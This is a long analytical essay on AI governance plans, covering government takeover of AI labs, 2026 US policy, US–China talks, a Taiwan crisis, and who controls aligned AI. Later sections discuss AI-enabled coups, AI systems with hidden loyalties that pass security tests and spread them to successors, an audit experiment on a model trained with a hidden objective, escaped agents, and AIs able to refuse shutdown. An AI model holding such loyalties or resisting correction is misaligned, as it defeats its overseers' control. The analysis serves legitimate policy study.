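The reader who doubted that a worried government would leave AI in private hands also explains, on the AI Futures Project's blog, how a government takeover might happen. He imagines presidential candidates competing to offer the most dramatic response to AI. In his scenario, the simplest proposal wins, and that is to take over companies that many voters dislike. He points out that America once took the similarly drastic step of banning alcohol.

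A congressional advisory commission has already formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). A large government role has many precedents. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* looks at 35 past American innovations and finds that the government led 78 percent of the megaprojects and 57 percent of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23 percent of past AI developments. These percentages are rough because there are so few cases. The government usually led through consortia and private contracts, so a takeover might look more like a very large contract than a seizure.

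An outright seizure could fail in court. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had needed authority from Congress.

A government takeover would help officials understand AI, since the researchers would work for them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends regular reports to senior officials and keeping the option of abandoning rapid development. But the government would then be both developer and regulator, and Plan A's many competing companies would be gone.

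Plan A says that nationalisation isn't the best response, and that its transparency rules would make it harder for the government to bully companies. These are reasons to avoid a takeover, but they don't show that a real president would avoid one. In the plan's main story, no takeover happens because America makes only good choices.

### What governments did in 2026

In June, after the alarm over Claude Mythos, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies made four commitments:

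1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord could make companies safer, and its measures might later become law, but it gives officials no new power to act if a company breaks its commitments.

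On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition. The change could worsen the government's understanding, because a spam filter and a system that outperforms every human expert might now have the same name.

Trump has repeatedly opposed slowing AI. In September he said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, according to the Associated Press, vowed never to "stifle" AI. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities is due within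 120 days, by 1 February 2027.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, so it may learn things they haven't disclosed. But its powers are designed to address deceptive or unfair business practices, and an AI could be dangerous without its developer deceiving anyone.

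American states have gone further than Congress. California's governor vetoed SB-1047 in 2024, but a year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in nearly $70 billion a year, according to Axios, or $1 million in under eight minutes. The Illinois law that will require incident reports within 72 hours also requires audits, which makes part of the voluntary accord mandatory. These laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

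The European Union has stronger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is an early test of whether it will use its powers. But another EU law, which came into force a week before the Commission could impose fines, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

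By December 2026, governments were paying more attention to AI, but the US government had not bound the companies to anything as demanding as the plans require. It had agreed to a dialogue with China about AI, but that was far short of a deal.

### The Covid precedent

Defenders of ambitious plans often answer "America would never do it" by pointing to the Covid pandemic. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted that a Republican president would soon approve generous unemployment benefits. Mowshowitz adds that lockdowns, vaccine mandates and trillions of dollars in cash payments also seemed impossible until the alternative looked worse.

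The US government did respond quickly to Covid-19. Trump signed a $2.2 trillion relief law on 27 March 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. His government paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and Americans began receiving them that December.

But money couldn't make up for poor preparation. The national stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks that officials thought the country would need in a year of severe pandemic. The first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty. The government had quickly declared an emergency, but the declaration triggered rules that stopped most other laboratories from using their own tests without federal approval until the end of February.

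Some of the boldest measures didn't last either. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or regular tests. The Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never funded the full plan. In August 2025 the health department cancelled about $500 million of vaccine projects using mRNA, the technology behind some of the most successful Covid vaccines.

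The response to Covid supports the claim that governments can act quickly on a very large scale, but it gives much less support to a plan that needs ten years of steady enforcement. The comparison also makes AI policy look easier than it is, because people could see Covid's death toll every day and many of the measures gave them money. Under an AI slowdown, companies and investors would have to give up money to prevent something that hadn't happened yet.

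Mowshowitz thinks better planning for Covid in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, even though most people dismissed it as crazy. For AI, that means testing verification hardware, drafting laws and training staff before a crisis, since a frightened Congress can supply money within weeks but can't supply any of those that quickly.

### Slow, captured or mistaken

A government is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. This can happen without corruption, because officials who depend on companies for all their information may come to see the risks as the companies do.

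| Plans | Slow government | Captured government | Quick but mistaken government |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement | The deal comes after takeoff has begun | Regulators raise the ceiling whenever companies are ready | A bad rule is hard to change because both countries have to agree |
| One careful leader | The leader can start alone but gets no help with rivals | Rivals get exemptions, and the leader's restraint achieves less | A clumsy takeover or order interrupts safety work and wastes the lead |
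| Deterrence | A rival finishes before anyone responds | Companies exaggerate foreign threats to win support | It attacks a harmless project |
| Resilience | Attackers get ahead of defenders | Money goes to products that companies want to sell | It wastes money, but local institutions can often correct the mistake |

Government slowness does the least immediate damage to a plan that relies on a careful leader. Haste is most dangerous for deterrence because an attack cannot be undone. Regulatory capture may be the most serious problem for Plan A, which keeps the companies in business and requires regulators to keep making difficult judgements for years. A halt would give companies fewer decisions to influence but a stronger reason to lobby for its repeal.

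### Signs of growing ability

Each ability has its own signposts:

- Understanding: CAISI publishes its own estimate of how much AI is speeding up research, using data that companies must provide.
- Deciding: a named official has the authority to stop a training run, and in a realistic exercise does so within days.
- Acting: Congress funds enough technical staff, and a regulator forces a company to change something important and wins the resulting court case.
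- Persisting: a law stays in force, with its budget, after control of the government passes to the other party.

Ethereum's Buterin suggests strengthening the second ability by having people who disagree about AI agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them much more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have quickly crossed many earlier red lines. A trigger would be more credible if Congress wrote it into law and specified which agency had to act, by when and with what money.

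Some evidence of whether governments can do their part will come soon. The New York and Illinois reporting rules take effect in 2027, and the Super Intelligence Force's report could lead to a budget and new legal powers, or only to another report. It will take longer to judge whether government efforts last, because the next president doesn't take office until January 2029.

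## Will US–China relations hold, and what if there is a crisis over Taiwan?

The president who takes office in January 2029 can't carry out Plan A without a willing partner in Beijing. Plans that depend on relations between the two countries make up to three assumptions:

1. The countries avoid a war with each other.
2. There is a deal that both governments would prefer to racing.
3. The deal lasts until it has done its job.

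Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. America and the Soviet Union avoided war for decades without agreeing to give up nuclear weapons, and America and Iran made a nuclear deal that soon collapsed. Plan A and the MIRI draft depend on all three assumptions. Plan C depends mainly on the first, at least until the leading company looks for a way to restrain its rivals.

### Is there a deal both would prefer?

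Plan A expects China to sign because China shares American fears about AI and would gain from an enforced tie in the AI race. In the story, America also has more computing power by 2029, which will widen its lead.

A growing lead gives the United States a motive to refuse a treaty. Some critics of the plan think China would accept equality but never a treaty that kept it behind, while the United States would insist on staying ahead.

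A deal can be better than a race for both countries without being equal, as an invented example shows. Call the benefits of advanced AI a prize worth 100, and suppose a race has a 40 percent chance of destroying it and a deal has a 15 percent chance. If both governments give America an 80 percent chance of winning the race, racing is worth 48 to America (0.6 × 80) and 12 to China (0.6 × 20). The deal is worth 85 in total, so both would gain if America took 60 and China took 25. But the even split that China wants would give America only 42.5, less than it expects from racing.

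A deal would be easier to reach if both governments thought the race was more dangerous. If they saw a 50 percent chance that it would destroy the prize, racing would be worth only 40 to America, and it would accept an even split. Overconfidence would make a deal harder. At the original 40 percent risk, if each government believed it had an 80 percent chance of winning, each would want at least 48, and no division of 85 could satisfy both.

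The real situation may resemble that last case. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan doubts that China would feel the need for a deal. China already leads America in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and many other technologies. Before signing, its leaders would have to believe that America's lead in AI would last, that a lead of about eight months could bring complete dominance, and that this was about to happen. Even if all this were true, they might not realize it in time.

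One of the plan's authors concedes that this would significantly weaken the argument for why China would want a deal. But he replies that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want one, because the side falling behind usually does. He may be right about which country would ask for the deal, but the leading country would still have to agree, so his reply mostly reverses the two countries' roles in the example.

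A better reply is that the two sides can bargain over more than chips. Plan A also adjusts each country's share of the world's robots, so a country that gave way on chips could get a larger share of robots in return.

A participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that a government has to be much more convinced of the danger to forgo superintelligence when its rival could build it secretly than to sign a deal that binds them both and that inspectors can check.

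### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The talks so far have been about a much smaller deal. China's commerce ministry says the US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry still called the talks the AI dialogue.

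A warning channel needs detailed rules before it is useful. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks should define a serious loss of control, decide which incidents a country has to report and how quickly, and settle what happens if it doesn't. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents.

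The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement is also only a small advance on what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

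The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials planned to hold the next session of the dialogue itself on 27 November. It is unclear from public reports whether the session took place.

None of this limits what either country may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire thinks current relations may not allow much more than the September results.

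The dialogue is more relevant to avoiding war than to ending the race. Suppose escaped AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid. Without a trusted channel, Washington would struggle to convince Beijing that the breach wasn't an American attack. Even a modest system for reporting incidents could prevent that mistake.

This arrangement is fragile, however, because it grew out of the trade negotiations, and a quarrel over trade could end it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, America tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

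The good relations also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, just when Plan A most depends on those relations.

### How long would a deal last?

The Plan A author's estimate of a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040 implies a risk of about 6 percent a year if the deal is signed in 2029. The 9 percent a year used earlier would mean about a 65 percent chance of failure over the same 11 years. Both figures presumably include failure because of a war, so it would be wrong to subtract a separate risk of war from the deal's chance of survival.

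New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty, shows how an agreement can weaken before it ends. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, which had little to do with nuclear limits. Russia promised to stay within those limits, but from then until the treaty expired in February 2026, each country had to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether the other was complying.

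An AI agreement would be in much worse trouble after three years without inspections, since a covert project might finish in that time.

The Iran nuclear deal, by contrast, failed because a new US president withdrew from it, which better inspections wouldn't have prevented. The deal took effect in January 2016, and inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Trump withdrew in May 2018 anyway because he thought the terms were bad. He could do this alone because the deal had never gone to the Senate as a treaty.

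An AI deal would also have to survive disagreements about its own rules. In Plan A's story, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it because tests before release would no longer show what a model could do later. The president calls Xi, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

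The critic who doubts that China needs a deal thinks countries would hesitate to sign an agreement that settled disputes this way. Trade agreements usually have a procedure that limits how much the stronger side can impose its will. But such a procedure is hard to design here, because Beijing would probably reject any tiebreaker that suited Washington. If other countries had votes, for example, China would worry that America's allies would outvote it.

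### When a collapse is worse than no deal

The Iran deal also shows how a failed agreement can leave things more dangerous than before. American officials estimated that before the deal, Iran needed two or three months to make enough material for one bomb, and that while the deal held, it needed about a year. By early 2023, they put the time at about 12 days, though Iran might have reached that point sooner without any deal.

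Computing power plays the same role under Plan A. The AI Futures Project estimates that a takeoff with a tenth of the computing power would be six times slower. If so, a takeoff that would have lasted a year had governments raced all along might take two months with ten times as much computing power, and about ten days with a hundred times as much.

This is why the plan has both countries promise that, if the deal ends, they will destroy the data centres built since it was signed, which are within each other's reach. That would leave them with roughly the computing power they started with.

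The destruction would have to be very thorough. If total computing power had grown a hundredfold and each side destroyed 90 percent of the added computing power, about 11 times the original amount would remain, and a takeoff would take about two months. Better algorithms would shorten the takeoff further.

If a deal collapsed, the world would still have what it had learned about alignment. It would be worse off than without a deal if the lost time mattered more than the extra years of research. If the deal collapsed in its second year, the world would have done little of that research, but it would also have built up less computing power. The worst case is a deal that lasts long enough for the world to accumulate a large stock of chips without making much progress on alignment.

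The promise to destroy data centres is also dangerous because, as the critic points out, either government could use it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, for instance, China might gain from destroying everyone's chips. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas detecting a forbidden takeoff would depend on a panel of experts who often disagreed.

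On the other hand, a country whose most valuable investments are within its rival's reach has a strong reason not to start a war, which could make the first assumption safer. But such threats tend to stop working when a government cares about something more than its economy, and China might care that much about Taiwan.

### Why Taiwan matters to every plan

China claims self-governing Taiwan as part of its territory. America sells Taiwan weapons and is deliberately vague about whether it would fight to defend the island. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories there, so a crisis over Taiwan would affect the AI race even if its cause had nothing to do with AI.

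There was no sign of an immediate crisis in late 2026. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reported in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi told Trump that Washington must keep doing what was necessary to avoid major setbacks in relations, and Trump said America did not support Taiwanese independence. Chinese military flights around the island fell to 171 in August, with none on four days, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor (2026). That is weak evidence about the future, since a government preparing a surprise would want to look calm.

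Even a small annual risk adds up over the length of these plans. If the chance of a war or blockade were 2 percent a year, the chance of one occurring would be about 20 percent during an 11-year plan and about 45 percent during a 30-year halt.

### Blockade or invasion

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run war games on both an invasion and a blockade of Taiwan. In 2025 it published the results of 26 blockade games, in which China tries to cut Taiwan off without landing troops. Taiwan's weakness was energy, nearly all of which it imports. CSIS estimated that without new deliveries, natural gas would run out in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks.

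AI chips are light and usually leave Taiwan by air, so a blockade that stopped only ships would hurt chip production mainly by disrupting the power supply. Taiwan could give chip factories priority for electricity, but it generates nearly half its power from gas, which arrives by ship. Chips take months to make, and power cuts can ruin those already on the production line. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce world economic output by about 5 percent in the first year.

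The earlier CSIS game, from 2023, simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most of its 24 rounds, America, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing, but they lost thousands of people, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, typically including two American aircraft carriers. The result depended on Taiwan resisting and on America joining the fight at once and using bases in Japan. The game left out nuclear weapons, so it can't show how likely such a war would be to turn nuclear. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output.

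Whoever won an invasion of Taiwan probably wouldn't have working chip factories, because the factories need a constant supply of foreign chemicals, spare parts, software and engineers. TSMC's chairman gave this reason in 2022 when he said that nobody could take control of the company by force. Replacing the lost production would probably take years. TSMC's factory in Arizona began making Nvidia's leading chips in 2025, but at first those chips had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, the final stage of assembly.

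### Chips, leads and inspectors

The shortage would affect America more than China, because America buys far more of these chips, but America would keep the chips it already had. If America started with 16 times China's computing power, as it roughly has now, and got no new chips while China's computing power doubled every year, China would still need four years to catch up. By the earlier estimate, each doubling of the advantage adds between 1.6 and 3.25 months to America's lead, so the lead would shrink by only that much each year.

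China's supply would suffer too, though perhaps less than before. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips that America lets them buy, as they try to develop their own. Export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency both reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's factories were destroyed, while America would lose as much as ever. A Chinese government that thought America was about to win the race might see a blockade as a way to slow America down. An AI deal that both sides trusted would remove that motive.

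A chip shortage would slow a takeoff and give safety researchers more time, but they might not be able to use it. Governments at war would want the remaining chips for weapons, hacking and intelligence, and officials who objected to deploying an unreliable model would struggle to prevent it.

A war over Taiwan would make inspections harder. It might destroy the TSMC production records that investigators need, or give one side control of them. Chinese inspectors could hardly stay in American data centres, or American inspectors in Chinese ones, while the two countries were fighting. Afterwards, inspectors would have to watch new factories in several countries instead of a few in one place. The existing stock of chips would be easier to count while nobody was adding to it, but each hidden chip would be more valuable.

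The United States and China could stop talking long before any fighting over Taiwan began. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several kinds of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change. After the United States later shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call. The two countries didn't agree to restore high-level military contacts until November 2023. A channel for AI incidents would help only if both governments kept answering it during a crisis.

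A frightening crisis over Taiwan that ended without a war might make both governments more willing to bargain, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the United States and the Soviet Union. Relying on this would be risky, because such a crisis could easily end in war.

### Do the plans deal with Taiwan?

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that America make AI chips at home because a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off its supply. But a crisis over Taiwan would also make sabotage under MAIM, the paper's deterrence proposal, hard to interpret. If Chinese hackers damaged an American data centre while warships were gathering around Taiwan, American officials would have to guess whether this was a limited warning about AI or the first move in a war.

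Google DeepMind's approach and Anthropic's bumpers leave out US–China relations. That is understandable in technical proposals, but both companies need a steady supply of chips, which a crisis over Taiwan could interrupt. Plan A prepares for its US–China deal to collapse for any reason, so it has a response if war breaks out in the 2030s. It is more vulnerable to a crisis in 2028 or 2029 that prevents the talks from starting.

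The families would fare differently under three kinds of relations:

| Plans | Steady rivalry | Talks break down | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement | Governments can prepare the terms and hardware, but need more shared alarm to sign | No deal, or a collapse with more computing power than at the start | Inspections end and both sides put AI to military use |
| One careful leader | The company can spend its lead as planned | It can't turn its lead into a lasting agreement | Military orders and chip shortages limit its choices |
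| Deterrence | States can keep threats limited and explain accidents | Accidents look more like attacks | Threats of sabotage mean little once the countries are already attacking each other |
| Resilience | Each country can strengthen its own defences | Defenders lose warnings from the other country | Preparations still help, but power and chip shortages slow repairs |

US–China relations in late 2026 were roughly a steady rivalry, and every family of plans can at least begin under those conditions. A breakdown in talks does the most harm to international agreements. Only resilience would still work during a war, and even then it would protect people from AI attacks but do nothing to stop the race.

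The obvious way to prepare for a war over Taiwan is to build more chip factories elsewhere. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a joint statement on economic security that America and Taiwan issued in January 2026, which includes their partnership in chips. But some Taiwanese fear that once America can get its chips elsewhere, it will have less reason to defend them. If Beijing came to the same conclusion, the new factories would make war more likely.

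## Will whoever controls aligned AI use it well?

Even if the United States and China stay at peace and researchers solve alignment, somebody has to give the AI its instructions. An AI that reliably follows instructions could help one government cure diseases and another find and arrest its critics, and it would be equally aligned in both cases.

Google DeepMind's approach and Anthropic's bumpers both end with an AI that does what its developer intends. Leading companies have made promises about power in other documents. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic trains Claude and can rewrite the constitution, so this protects people less against Anthropic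 than against its customers. One of Plan A's authors, replying to a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan, says that some older safety proposals would have concentrated power hugely to stop misaligned AI, and that the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI are "basically that or worse".

### A committee, a national project and a president

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In one, AI kills everybody. In the other, the US government merges the leading AI projects, outside researchers help with alignment, and the superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee uses its power well enough that the world prospers. Mowshowitz calls this ending a "hail mary pass" and not really a plan, because the writers made things turn out well to show that it was possible. 80,000 Hours describes the two endings as human extinction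 and an irreversible concentration of power, so anyone who doubts that the committee would use its power well would count both as catastrophes.

Proposals for a single American project are more open about the problem. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris warn that existing checks and balances weren't designed for superintelligence. They want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked. They also want an economic "offramp" that eventually passes the benefits to ordinary Americans.

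The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. Only the president can order a launch, and nobody else has to agree. The codes and two-person crews are there to stop anyone launching without that order. In Richard Nixon's last days in office in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. He had no clear legal right to do this, and it could only have worked because people carry out the orders, whereas an AI that followed the official chain of command would have obeyed Nixon.

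*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes checks inside the project. Staff would have formal ways to dissent and stronger whistleblower protection, and technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would also plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. These measures would help if a well-meaning leader was making a mistake, but they would help less if a leader wanted to seize power, because that leader could replace the staff who objected.

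### How a small group could seize power

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them were reluctant to use force, enough members got inside to vote martial law down, and it ended within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed the president from office, it credited that outcome partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

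*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely to attempt such a coup.

AI would give more power to whoever controls it, partly by replacing the people who can now refuse orders. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, but an AI workforce could be loyal to one person. *Liberty by Design* makes the same argument about companies, which fail if all their employees leave. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. A board with an AI workforce could have ignored the threat.

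AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots that pass security tests while secretly loyal to the head of the company that built them. If AIs help train their successors, a hidden loyalty could spread to later models that no person had tampered with.

A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to gain power quietly until they were strong enough to act openly.

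In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson says AI could also strengthen an armed uprising or an attempt to remove checks and balances from within. For example, a government with millions of AI workers might seize power without soldiers or anything that looked like a coup, by acting too fast for judges, journalists and opposition parties to keep up.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says he doesn't think anyone at the leading companies is explicitly planning a coup today. That is only mildly comforting, since few people would plan a coup before one was possible.

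People who use AI to stage a coup might also hand power to misaligned AI by accident. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those AIs under control. So even someone who worries only about AI takeover has a reason to prevent coups.

A participant in an online debate argues that rule by one person might not be so bad for everyone else, because superintelligence would make a high standard of living so cheap that even a slightly altruistic ruler would provide one for everybody. This might be true of a ruler who was merely greedy. But rulers have also persecuted people out of fear, revenge or ideology, and cheap goods wouldn't protect anyone from that. People also couldn't replace a ruler who stopped being generous.

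### Safeguards, and how to test them

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best AI with several outside groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one company had hidden a loyalty in its robots, the army would still have robots from other suppliers.

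Another proposal is to train AIs to obey the law and the rules of their organisation, whoever gives the orders. An AI that received a suspicious order would report it to several people, so no single boss could suppress the report. This would partly replace the reluctance that South Korea's soldiers showed.

Hidden loyalties are the hardest part to check. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This suggests that auditors need much more than a customer's access, though one experiment can't show how they would do against a company that was trying hard to fool them.

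### One controller or several?

A single controller could end the race. It could pause development for years without a rival overtaking it, and nobody else would have a superintelligence to misuse. If AI makes some kinds of attack much easier than defence, somebody has to be strong enough to restrict who can build the most powerful systems. Enforcing that restriction gets harder as training gets cheaper. One defender of this view would therefore accept a small number of AIs and look for ways to give more people a say over them. For instance, Congress could vote on an AI's priorities, or the AI could consult digital stand-ins for voters.

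The case for spreading control is that one bad leader or decision can't ruin everything. People can switch suppliers, and rivals have a reason to expose each other's faults. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if control is instead concentrated in one to five companies, and each runs a million copies of one to three top models, then roughly ten minds decide almost everything.

Spreading control also adds risk, and a rough calculation shows when it is worth it. Suppose each controller has a 10 percent chance of being someone who would badly misuse superintelligence. With five independent controllers, the chance that at least one is bad is 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5), but the chance that three or more are bad is under 1 percent. Five controllers are therefore much more dangerous than one if any of them could cause a catastrophe alone, perhaps with an engineered virus, but much safer if a bad controller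 has to overpower the others first.

The second figure depends on the controllers staying independent. Kokotajlo worries that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could get together and rule as an oligarchy.

### Plan A's answer

Plan A tries to get the benefits of having several controllers while limiting the danger from reckless users. Under the plan, companies in several countries reach about the same level of AI. They publish their training methods but not the finished models, so a terrorist could use a model but couldn't train away its refusal to help with weapons.

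Openness about how AIs are trained is meant to deal with hidden loyalties and biases. Kokotajlo compares it to the list of ingredients on food. If somebody found that Claude was biased towards Anthropic, outsiders could look at how Anthropic trained it and judge whether the bias was deliberate. They could also see whether a president had secretly ordered companies to make their AIs loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. Auditors could do some of this without full publication, but a company or government might corrupt them, and they couldn't discuss what they saw with other experts. Even if companies published their methods, inspectors would have to confirm that the AI people use came from the training described.

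When Rodriguez asked whether all this would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, Kokotajlo said he didn't think it was enough. The plan adds a citizen's dividend, honest AI advisers for voters and possible limits on AI persuasion, all of which should give ordinary people more power. But he claims only that power would be less concentrated than under the alternative plans, not less concentrated than today.

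Plan A's handoff around 2040 would also give aligned AIs an effective veto over the state's most dangerous powers. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

Such a veto depends on the AI's values. Alexander expects people to spend years debating how far AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. He thinks each country will probably give its AIs its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals. But if a ruler chooses the values, he can choose ones that never require the AI to stop him. The veto restrains the ruler only if the AI is bound by something he can't change alone, such as a constitution.

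It also requires an AI that can disobey. Developers usually want an AI to accept correction in case they made a mistake in training it, but an AI that can refuse to join a coup might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. One compromise would be an AI that may decline to act but never acts against its overseers, like a soldier who stays in the barracks. That would stop a coup that needed AI soldiers, while still letting people switch the AI off. Giving AIs control of nuclear missiles goes beyond this compromise, so the plan waits until people are very sure of them.

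The years before 2040 are also a problem, because leaders could have expert-level AI workforces by the mid-2030s, well before any AI has a veto. During that time, inspectors' equipment in the data centres could make it easy for governments to read what people say to their AIs. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan notes that the plan would let companies run at most 100,000 H100 equivalents for consumers with a promise not to store their conversations, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic promise, and 100 billion with no such promise. If companies used their full allowance, about one-millionth of that computing power would have the stronger protection. The Plan A author replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D.

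A commenter in the same discussion objects that a government could keep the parts of Plan A that it likes and drop the rest. Any plan that spreads power has a slightly different version that leaves more of it with whoever carries out the plan, and the commenter thinks they would always choose that version. Kokotajlo partly answers this by arguing that a president or chief executive who tries for total power may well lose to someone else, so even ambitious people should want a deal that leaves everybody with something. This gives the powerful a reason not to fight each other, but no reason to protect the public's privacy, which they could all agree to drop.

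### Do the rulers get tested too?

Another critic says that AIs are tested constantly under Plan A, but the regulators and presidents who interpret the results face no comparable tests. An appendix to the plan supports this criticism, because many of the possible failures it describes are human ones, such as regulators deferring too much to companies, officials approving safety cases because they want to succeed, and a leader deciding that it is time to race ahead.

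This criticism is slightly unfair to the plan. In its story, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to answer questions under them about what they have done and intend to do. Kokotajlo admits this could go badly wrong if leaders used the detectors to find whistleblowers but never took the tests themselves. He would still allow the detectors, because a secret military project might build them despite a ban, and then only the powerful would have them.

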